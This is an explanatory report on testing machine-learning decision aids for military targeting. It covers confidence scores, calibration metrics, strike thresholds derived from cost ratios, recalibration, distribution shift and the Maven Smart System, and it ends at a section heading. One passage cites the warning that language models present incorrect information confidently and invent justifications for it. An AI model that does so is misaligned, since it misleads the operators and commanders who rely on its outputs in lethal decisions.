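# Validating machine-learning decision aids for military use: confidence, traceability and operator training

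## How a military decision aid produces a recommendation

A military decision aid is software that gives a person an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Much of the literature calls it a decision support system. Armed forces use these aids to allocate supplies, estimate how likely a scenario is, match weapons to targets and label what appears in surveillance footage. Many newer aids use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Whether a commander can rely on their output depends on how developers test the aids, what records those developers keep and how operators learn to use them.

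*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision aids to the 1970s, when designers built them from intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the simple example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A person wrote the formula for that calculation and anyone can check it, whereas a machine-learning aid contains no such formula. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that such an aid might identify an object as a missile by how closely it matches objects labeled "missile" in its training data. Because the match is a matter of degree, the answer usually comes with a number.

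Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to the ICRC definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt. A decision aid instead displays its output to a person, who decides whether to act on it. The same vehicle detector could be used in either, so a system cannot be classified by its software alone. The distinction can also be unclear in practice. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that words like "support" and "aid" presuppose that the software helps the person deciding, and the ICRC worries about users who merely provide a "rubber stamp".

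### From a drone's camera to a commander

Suppose a drone circles above a road and an aid labels the vehicles in its video. The camera produces frames, each a grid of pixels, and the aircraft adds the time, its own position and the angle of the lens. Haze or distance can leave only a few dozen pixels showing a tank. An error in the recorded position puts a correct label in the wrong place. Some aids start from a database record instead of a sensor, such as one listing a building as a barracks. A record can be years out of date and look the same as a current one, a danger that is relevant to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

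Each frame then goes to the model, which is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, or parameters, training has set. For every vehicle-like patch it draws a box and computes a raw number z for each class on a fixed list. A common recipe, the softmax function, turns these into scores between 0 and 1:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

If the list contains tank, lorry and car, and their raw numbers are 3, 1.3 and 0, the scores are 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. The scores always add up to one, so if the camera films a tractor, which is not on the list, the formula still divides the full score among tank, lorry and car. Designers can add an "other" class, but it helps only to the extent that the examples of "other" resemble the unlisted objects the camera films.

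The aid then applies a threshold, the score below which it shows nothing. In footage containing 40 tanks, for example, an aid with a threshold of 0.5 might mark 36 of them, along with 50 tractors, lorries and shadows. At 0.9 it might mark 22 tanks and only 4 other things. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but misses more tanks, and the right setting depends on the job. An analyst who wants suggestions about where to look can tolerate many false alarms, while somebody nominating targets cannot. Often a developer or administrator has chosen the setting before the operator starts work. The operator can reject a false alarm but has little chance of correcting a miss, because the aid draws no box around a vehicle that scores below the threshold.

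The display drops more information. If every box has the same colour and no number, a box with a score of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99. Even if the display shows the score, the operator has to know what it means.

The operator then confirms, rejects or corrects the label. The operator can err by accepting a wrong label (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance). Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other available information, makes over-reliance more likely. The ICRC notes that this danger grows when the output fits what the user already expected, and that time pressure can prevent the user from checking other sources thoroughly.

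A confirmed label goes into a target record, which is sent to a commander. The record may list "tank" among many other entries, without its score. The commander must also judge things that a vehicle-type score doesn't cover, such as whose tank it is, what it is doing and who lives next to the road. The ICRC stresses that, under the law of armed conflict, people must decide whether an object is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and that a technical indicator cannot replace their judgement.

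Errors made in early steps carry through to the final recommendation. The ICRC gives an example of the output that developers are working towards, an "85% confidence prediction" that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat, followed by advice to strike it with long-range artillery. This output contains at least four claims: the vehicle is a battle tank, it belongs to the enemy, it poses a threat, and artillery is the best response. A video classifier can estimate the probability of the first claim but provides little evidence for the others. Suppose the chance that the vehicle is a tank is 0.95, the chance that a tank here is hostile is 0.9, and the chance that a hostile tank here poses a threat is 0.8. The chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. An operator who reads the classifier's 0.95 as confidence in the whole statement is badly misled, even though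 that figure is correct for the first claim.

### Classifiers, fusion platforms and generative models

The vehicle labeller is a classifier, meaning that it assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Face recognition is closely related. Wood and colleagues describe the face recognition system that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine, and they call its overall reliability unclear. The company says the system draws on 2 billion images from Russian social media. In principle, such tools are the easiest to check, because each answer is right or wrong and somebody can often find out which.

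A data-fusion platform combines the outputs of many sensors, classifiers and databases into one picture, or into one record about one target. Wood and colleagues examine one example, MetaConstellation, made by the American software company Palantir. It takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts, runs image and language models over the data, and, according to Palantir, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Fusion can introduce its own errors, such as attaching a radio intercept to the wrong vehicle. The platform may also receive one report through two feeds and present it as two reports that agree, which makes weak evidence look strong.

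Generative models, including large language models, produce text such as intelligence summaries, draft assessments and courses of action (candidate plans for carrying out a military task). Their answers don't come from a fixed list, and competent officers may disagree about whether a plan is good, so there is often no answer key to test against. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and make up justifications for it. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Physical laws can be used to predict where a shell will land, but software cannot remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do tomorrow, even when its answer is fluent.

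### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the best-documented current aid, combines all of these. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and remains the main contractor. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes the platform as owned by the government and developed by Palantir.

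Maven puts drone video, satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, and people review the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. A ranking algorithm proposes which weapon to use.

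Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Much of that was tedious. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. But moving detections by hand also gave people a chance to notice mistakes. A report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, commissioned by the ICRC, argues against merging the steps because doing so can leave the person with nothing to do except approve or refuse a finished plan.

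Use of the system has spread quickly. By March 2026 every US combatant command had it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025, and Janes, the defence publisher, reported that it was at two of the alliance's headquarters. The former Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for the American system. It is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order changed the government's terminology. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople declined in November to confirm who directs the Maven programme.

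The published evidence on how well Maven works mostly concerns speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without reducing analytical rigour, but the figures it gives are counts of targets, staff and users, not error rates.

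Language models entered Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects outside models to the company's software. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS list tools for analysing uploaded files, building interactive assistants, and creating and testing functions without writing code. Another feature uses a language model to search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

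Until 2026 these tools ran on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that month that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". He added that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). These secondhand impressions don't establish how accurate the models are.

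Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the vendor Palantir, said in October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said the people who build an application choose among them. Two Maven tools that look alike may therefore run on different models, in which case an operator can learn little about one from a test of the other.

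### Training, testing, verification and validation

Training data are the examples used to set a model's parameters. For the vehicle labeller, they are video frames in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled its type. Training adjusts the parameters to make the model's output match those labels as closely as possible, including the labels that people got wrong. If all the frames show desert in summer, training does not prepare the model for a forest in snow.

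Test data are labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure the finished model. They must not include near-copies of training examples. Neighbouring frames from one flight, for example, are nearly identical, so a developer who puts half of them into training and half into the test will mostly measure how well the model has memorised that flight.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. The labeller's specification might require it to find nine in ten tanks in a given set of footage shot from a specified height, keep up with live video and log every output. Engineers can check each requirement without judging whether the specification sets the right ones.

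Validation checks whether the system does what its users need under the conditions of its intended use. The labeller could pass every verification check and still fail validation, because the specification omitted decoys or because analysts with the aid find no more tanks than analysts without it. Armed forces have their own rules for such tests, and machine learning makes the tests harder to design. The ICRC notes that it is difficult to collect training and test data that represent what the system will meet in use, and that some errors cannot be anticipated in testing. An enemy also has reason to change its behaviour once it knows which features the software detects.

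An operator who sees a box marked "tank, 0.81" needs to know three things. The first is how likely the label is to be right, which depends on whether the score is calibrated, meaning that labels scored 0.81 are correct about 81% of the time. The second is what the label is based on, including which camera took the image and when, which version of the model processed it, and which older record was used. The third is whether anyone has shown that the aid works in similar conditions, with this weather, this enemy and a crew at the end of a long shift.

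## What a confidence score means and how to check it

*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks article by military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson, describes an imagined future patrol. A reconnaissance soldier sends a pocket-sized drone down the trail ahead of the platoon. Fifteen minutes later, an app on the soldier's tablet shows three men a kilometre away and approaching. The app uses their location, activity and appearance to compute a 59% chance that they are hostile. It then offers three options: investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike.

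Eichler and Thompson point out that one soldier might treat 59% as a coin toss while another treats it as bound to happen. They explain that in 59 cases out of 100 the group "will be deemed hostile". But a soldier who knows this still doesn't know what the number refers to. "Hostile" could mean that the men belong to an enemy force, that they are armed, or that they intend to attack this platoon, and each of these has its own probability. The number could also describe either the group or each man in it. If each man separately had a 59% chance of being hostile, the chance that all three are hostile would be only 21%, while the chance that at least one is would be 93%. (Men who walk together are probably on the same side, which would bring both figures closer to 59%.)

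The 100 cases also need a definition. They could be groups of actors whom the developers filmed at a training range, or groups that patrols met in this valley last month. Somebody also has to find out the correct answer for each case. An analyst can often settle whether a vehicle was a tank by looking at a sharper picture. But if the platoon lets the three men pass, it may never learn who they were, and if it kills them, its report may list them as fighters anyway. Developers who test the app against such reports would be measuring how often soldiers judged people to be hostile rather than how often those people were hostile.

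### Four meanings of confidence

In its simplest use, "confidence" means a model's raw score, such as the 0.81 that the softmax formula gave the label "tank" in the earlier example. The formula doesn't guarantee that 81% of labels with that score are right. Likewise, a language model that writes "I am 85% confident" is not guaranteed to be right 85% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) cites research that found almost no relation between such statements and how often earlier language models were right.

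A calibrated probability is a score that somebody has compared with outcomes and found to match how often they occur. If the app's scores are calibrated, 59% of the groups scored at 59% are hostile. A raw score looks the same on the screen, so the soldier can't tell the two apart without knowing about that comparison.

US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In the directive, "confidence" describes the basis for a judgement, including how much source material there is, how good it is and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts express probability separately, in phrases tied to ranges. "Likely" means 55–80%, so the three men are "likely" hostile, while "roughly even chance" means 45–55%. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The director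 approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

This distinction would help the soldier, because a single percentage doesn't show how much more footage could change it. Suppose the app gives 59% to two groups, one that the drone has filmed clearly from several angles and another that it has filmed in a single blurred frame. Another pass is unlikely to change the first group's figure much, but it could move the second group's to 20% or 90%.

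Analysts have found likelihood and confidence hard to keep apart, though. A National Intelligence University paper, which the government released in 2024, explains that the factors behind a likelihood are also behind the confidence in it. Its example of a nonsensical result is analysts writing that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then adding that they have low confidence in this. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, but dropped the experiment.

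Institutions also use "confidence" to describe trust in a whole system and its users instead of in one output. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international software standard, under which greater dependence on a system requires stronger grounds for trusting it. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, make justified confidence one of five tests that a military AI system should pass before deployment. They note that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or just provides recommendations. An army could have justified confidence in an app that often returns 59%, provided that the figure is accurate and soldiers know what to do with it, but it would have no such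 grounds for trusting a 99% score from an untested app.

### Calibration and discrimination

Written as a formula, calibration means that

P(output is right | score = p) = p, for every value of p

The left-hand side is the share of outputs with a score of p that are right. Calibration is therefore a property of many outputs together, not of a single output. The three men either are hostile or are not, so a score of 0.59 will be off by 0.41 or by 0.59. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a similar example. One surprising outcome doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

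Discrimination is a score's ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A score can be well calibrated but discriminate badly, or the reverse. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, 30 of which are tanks. An aid that gives every vehicle a 0.30 chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of them are tanks, but it doesn't help an operator choose which vehicle to examine. Another aid gives every tank 0.60 and every other vehicle 0.55. It separates the two groups perfectly, but an operator who believes its numbers will think each of the other 70 vehicles is probably a tank.

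The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen tank has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-tank, with ties counting as half. The aid that gives everything 0.30 has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, and the other aid has the maximum of 1. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that AUROC is independent of calibration. It uses only the order of the scores, so the second aid's AUROC would still be 1 if it gave tanks 0.02 and everything else 0.01.

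Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a developer finds that vehicles scored 0.60 are always tanks and those scored 0.55 never are, they can change the displayed scores to match. Changing the scores can't help an aid that gives every vehicle 0.30, because its scores contain no information about which vehicles are tanks.

Accuracy alone measures neither property. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. The guidebook therefore adds precision (the share of alerts that are right), recall (the share of real targets that the system finds) and curves that plot the trade-off between finding targets and raising false alarms. But its section on classification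 metrics includes no measure of calibration. With a threshold of 0.58, the aid that scores lorries at 0.55 would have perfect precision and recall, so a test team that used only these metrics could find no fault with it.

When there are more than two classes, "calibrated" has several meanings. Lane explains that testers most often check only the class with the highest score. For the vehicle that received 0.81 for tank, 0.15 for lorry and 0.04 for car, the operator could use such a test to judge whether to believe the 0.81 but not the 0.15, which could matter more if the lorry might be carrying refugees. Class-wise calibration requires the scores for each class to be right separately, so that overconfidence about tanks can't cancel out underconfidence about lorries. The strictest definition requires the whole set of scores to be right together.

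### Comparing scores with outcomes

Testers often begin with a reliability diagram. They sort the outputs by score, group them into bins, and plot each bin's average score against the share of its outputs that were right. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, and a point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence. Suppose that a test of 400 alerts produces these results:

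| Score | Alerts | Right | Share right | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 100 | 59 | 0.59 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between score and outcome, weighting each bin by its number of outputs:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share right − average score|

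ECE = (100/400) × 0.15 + (200/400) × 0 + (100/400) × 0 = 0.0375

The confidence score is 15 percentage points too high for the alerts at 0.95, which operators are most likely to act on. An operator who trusts that score expects 5 false alarms in 100 alerts and gets 20. The average error is still less than four points because it includes the 300 well-calibrated alerts, which are less likely to lead to action.

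ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins, a weakness that Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues discuss in *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods. If 74 of the alerts at 0.59 had been right instead of 59, those alerts would be underconfident by 15 points, and the ECE with three bins would be 0.075. With all 400 alerts in one bin, however, the ECE would be zero, because the average score and the share of right alerts would both be 0.76.

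The unit of counting also matters. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies finding people in infrared images from drones, concludes that averaging errors over detections instead of images fundamentally alters the result. An average over detections gives more weight to crowded images, while an average over images weights every image equally. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a reported ECE of 0.02 unless the vendor also describes the bins, the unit of counting and the test data.

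A bin can sit exactly on the diagonal even when its score is wrong for particular groups of inputs. Of the 200 alerts at 0.75, perhaps 100 came from open desert, where 90 were right, and 100 from the edge of a wood, where 60 were right. Overall, 150 of the 200 were right, which matches the score. But an operator near the wood would see 75% when the real figure was 60%. Lane describes a version of the reliability diagram that splits each bin into groups to show these differences. The tester needs data on the inputs as well as the scores, and some systems don't supply the input data.

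The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the score q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (q_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better, and overstating or understating a probability raises the expected score. Roitman calculates that if the true chance of an event is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, while one who reports either 0.9 or 0.5 can expect 0.25.

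For the 400 alerts, the Brier score is 0.1999. The aid was right on 289 of them, or about 72%. If it had put that percentage on every alert, its Brier score would have been 0.2005. Taken at face value, the scores are therefore hardly better than no scores at all, and the ECE of 0.0375 does not show this. Changing the 0.95 scores to 0.80 would improve the Brier score only to 0.194. The larger problem is weak discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.60, a right alert has only a slightly better than even chance of ranking above a wrong one.

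### When a score is high enough to act on

The commission on AI asked "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" For a single decision, the answer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the three men are hostile, C the cost of striking them if they are not, and M the cost of missing them, that is, of holding fire if they are hostile. Suppose that right decisions cost nothing. Striking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because that is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Striking is the cheaper choice only if

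(1 − p) × C < p × M

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

The threshold for acting is therefore p = C/(C + M), where C is the harm from a wrongful strike and M is the harm from a miss. If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. At p = 0.59, striking has an expected harm of 0.41 × 19M, or about 7.8M, compared with 0.59M for holding fire.

The soldier can also investigate further. Suppose that another pass by the drone would settle the matter. Without it, the best choice is to hold fire, with an expected loss of 0.59M, so the extra pass is worthwhile if the loss from added time and exposure is smaller than that. If the score were 5%, that loss would have to be less than 0.05M. A score of 59% is therefore a reason to look again, and with these losses another look becomes more valuable as the score rises, up to the threshold for striking.

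Each option has its own threshold, because the harm from a mistake differs between options. Passing the track to an aircraft that will only watch the men does little harm if they turn out to be farmers. If that mistake is a quarter as harmful as losing sight of real attackers, the threshold is 20%, and 59% is well above it.

Roitman, who gives a threshold of the same form, stresses that it is valid only if p is calibrated. In the test above, the 100 alerts at 0.95 reach the threshold for a strike, but their true chance of being right is 0.80. Striking on one of them has an expected loss of 0.20 × 19M, or 3.8M, while holding fire has an expected loss of 0.8M, so an operator who followed the rule would make the worse choice on every one of these alerts.

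An obvious objection is that these harms can't be measured on one scale. A wrongful strike would harm the people on the trail, a miss would harm the platoon, and the platoon's side chooses the ratio between them. The Department of Defense guidebook supports a narrower version of this objection. It warns against summary scores that treat precision and recall as equally important, and says that some levels of either are unacceptable, so a gain in one may not make up for a loss in the other. The law also can't be reduced to such a ratio, and no value of p can replace the legal judgements that the ICRC reserves for people.

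This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the formula as permission to strike, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the costs unstated. A unit that strikes whenever the true chance is 80% is acting as if a wrongful strike were only four times as bad as a miss, even if nobody has said so. Commanders can work backwards from a proposed threshold to the ratio it implies, and reject the threshold if they find the ratio indefensible. Used this way, the formula rules out strikes below the threshold but leaves open the legal and moral questions about strikes above it.

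### Correcting miscalibrated scores

Developers can often correct a model's scores without retraining it. They compare the scores with the outcomes on labelled examples kept out of training, then fit a function that turns each score into a more accurate one. This is called recalibration, or post-hoc calibration.

The best-known methods are fairly old. Platt scaling, from around 2000, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression, from 2002, fits a staircase that never falls. In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that the deep networks of the time were systematically miscalibrated and that temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, corrected this surprisingly well. Temperature scaling divides each raw number z by a temperature T before applying the softmax formula. With T = 2, the tank's score falls from 0.81 to 0.61. The order of the classes doesn't change,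 so the aid still labels the vehicle a tank. The 2017 finding of miscalibration is no longer a safe guide to current models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that newer networks are often better calibrated from the start, but it still describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work.

A single temperature treats all scores alike, and *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) warns that it may correct some ranges too much and others too little. For the 400 alerts, a temperature of about 2.12 lowers 0.95 to the correct 0.80, but it also lowers two scores that were already correct, from 0.75 to 0.63 and from 0.59 to 0.54. The ECE roughly doubles, from 0.0375 to 0.074. In practice, a developer would choose a compromise temperature that left every group somewhat wrong.

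Isotonic regression could fix this case exactly by mapping 0.95 to 0.80 and leaving the other scores alone, but its flexibility makes it less stable when there are few examples to fit. The corrected aid would never show a score above 0.80, so none of its alerts could reach a threshold of 0.95. This is the correct result, because at a cost ratio of 19 to 1, the aid's evidence alone is never enough for a strike.

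*CalArena*, by Berta and colleagues, is the best recent comparison of correction methods. It tests dozens of them on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. Smooth correction curves did better than methods that sort scores into bins, and problems with many classes needed methods designed for them. General-purpose machine-learning models did poorly as correction functions. The paper ranks methods by their improvement in measures such as the Brier score instead of by ECE, because a method can reduce calibration error while damaging discrimination. Only 41 of the experiments used images, all from standard collections of subjects such as medical scans, animals and street numbers. The results are a good guide to which methods to try first on drone footage, but those methods still need to be tested on that footage.

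*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), an earlier paper by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, presents a method for many classes. Matrix scaling lets the corrected score for "tank" depend on the raw numbers for every class, which is useful if the model confuses tanks with lorries but not with cars. The number of adjustable values grows quickly with the number of classes, so the method can fit chance patterns in a small set of examples. The structured version constrains those values, and it performed substantially better than the older methods. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) instead builds the correction into training, so no examples need to be set aside for it.

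Detectors that draw boxes around objects give each box a score, but they give no probability that a stretch of road without boxes is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive one from two standard detectors. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.99 to 0.002 for test regions of one size, but the error returned to about its original level for regions of other sizes. A patrol whose screen shows no alerts therefore has no calibrated probability that the road is clear, even if the scores on its alerts are well calibrated.

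Recalibration also doesn't make a model better at detecting objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

### What the soldier's app would need

The soldier on the trail could use the 59% only if the app stated which event it refers to. "At least one of these men is an armed member of an enemy force" is long for a small screen, but an investigator could later check whether it was true. The app would also have to state which population the figure is based on, such as groups of men on foot whom drones filmed in this province over the past three months. Scores that were accurate for that population may be badly wrong in a province where fighters are rarer.

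The developers would then have to show that the scores are calibrated in the range where soldiers act on them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews research that similarly recommends testing detectors at the threshold the deployed system will use. If commanders allow a strike to be considered only when the score is above 0.95, they need a separate calibration result for alerts above 0.95, because an ECE for all alerts does not show how well those scores are calibrated. The test needs enough of these alerts to be informative.

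The scores must also discriminate, which means separating likely cases from unlikely ones. If the app gives nearly every group of men a score between 55% and 65%, the scores might be perfectly calibrated and still give the soldier no more information than the average rate, which could be stated once in the morning briefing.

Finally, the score has to be linked to an action the soldier can take. Commanders could set a threshold for each of the three options before the patrol leaves, so that nobody has to weigh the consequences while the men are approaching. At 59%, the soldier would send the drone back for a closer look and would need to know what to look for. Eichler and Thompson suggest clothing, since local fighters may wear a particular style that the soldier knows about but the app does not take into account.

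## When confidence scores fail in the field

Suppose the developers of the soldier's app counted outcomes in one province and found that 59% of the groups that scored 59% were hostile. The brigade then moves to another province, where the app still shows 59% but nobody has counted outcomes. This kind of difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift.

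Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it was trained on images of Houston, it might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. They warn that operators can't always tell when an aid has become less accurate.

### When hostile vehicles become rarer

A score can mislead even if every vehicle looks just as it did in the test. Suppose an aid catches 90% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The share of its alarms that are right depends on the base rate, which is how common hostile vehicles are among all the vehicles it sees. For 1,000 vehicles:

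| Hostile vehicles | Hostile and flagged | Others flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If an aid flags nine in ten hostile vehicles and one in ten of the others, its developers could truthfully report that 90% of its alarms were right when they tested it on footage in which half the vehicles were hostile. On a supply road where 5% of vehicles are hostile, about two in three of its alarms would be false. To get back to 90% there while still catching nine in ten hostile vehicles, the aid could flag only about one in 190 of the others.

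The same arithmetic changes the scores. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the test)

If a model is calibrated at a base rate of 50% (odds of 1 to 1), a score of 0.95 means the odds are 19 to 1 that an alert is correct. If the base rate falls to 5% (odds of 1 to 19), the same score means odds of only 1 to 1. An alert that just meets the 0.95 threshold for a strike then has a 50% chance of being wrong.

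Developers can make this correction without retraining the model if they know the new base rate, which they can sometimes estimate from the share of vehicles the aid flags. If the base rate is b, that share is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b), so a unit that sees the aid flag 14% of vehicles can work out that b is 5%. But this works only if the aid still catches 90% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If fog raised the false-alarm rate to 14% on a road with no hostile vehicles, the unit would still estimate a base rate of 5%.

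### Weather, terrain and sensors

In practice, how things look usually changes too. The causes include differences in road networks, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle, according to *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory. For infrared cameras on drones, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) adds time of day, altitude and the sensor itself.

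Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, tested how weather affects object detection in drone images of a simulated city. They trained a detector on clear images to find vehicles, pedestrians, vegetation and buildings. In clear weather, 75% of its detections were right and it found 62% of the objects. On three test sets that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, 16% to 50% of its detections were right and it found 14% to 35% of the objects. Detectors trained in one kind of bad weather did better, but still found only about a quarter of the objects on the hardest set. Real fog may affect detection more or less than simulated fog does.

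Radar can produce images through cloud and at night, but it has similar problems with terrain. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. (Guessing at random would give 2.5%.)

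Shaya traced part of the problem to the background. A network given only the ground around the vehicle, with the vehicle blanked out, still identified its type correctly 75.6% of the time in the training scenes. In the new scenes the background was misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. Researchers had found the same weakness in 2004 and 2005 in MSTAR, an older radar benchmark of ten military vehicles. Modern networks get about 99% on MSTAR, and Shaya's network got 73.3% from only a thin frame of ground at the edge of each image.

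The angle from which the radar looks down also matters. With the same amount of training data, Shaya's networks averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. A larger model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem of changed scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), written by the dataset's makers, had also reported an unsuccessful search for a good way to handle new scenes and angles.

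*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that detectors performed much worse when moved between thermal camera systems. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, they missed more than half of the drones. Some lost a drone completely after the camera automatically adjusted its contrast. When a detector misses a drone, nothing on the screen warns the operator.

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, but a confidence score can stay reliable when accuracy falls. If a network is right 23% of the time in a new scene and its scores average 0.23, the operator knows not to rely on it. Evidence on calibration suggests that scores usually don't fall as far as accuracy does. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) took a network trained on digits from postal codes and house numbers and tested it on a different collection of handwritten digits. Its expected calibration error rose from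 about 0.015 to 0.16. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that some models that label the ground in overhead imagery were overconfident where cloud hid it. One explanation, in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), is that networks learn to identify vehicles partly from fine image noise instead of shape, and so make confident mistakes when conditions change that noise.

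### Objects missing from the training data

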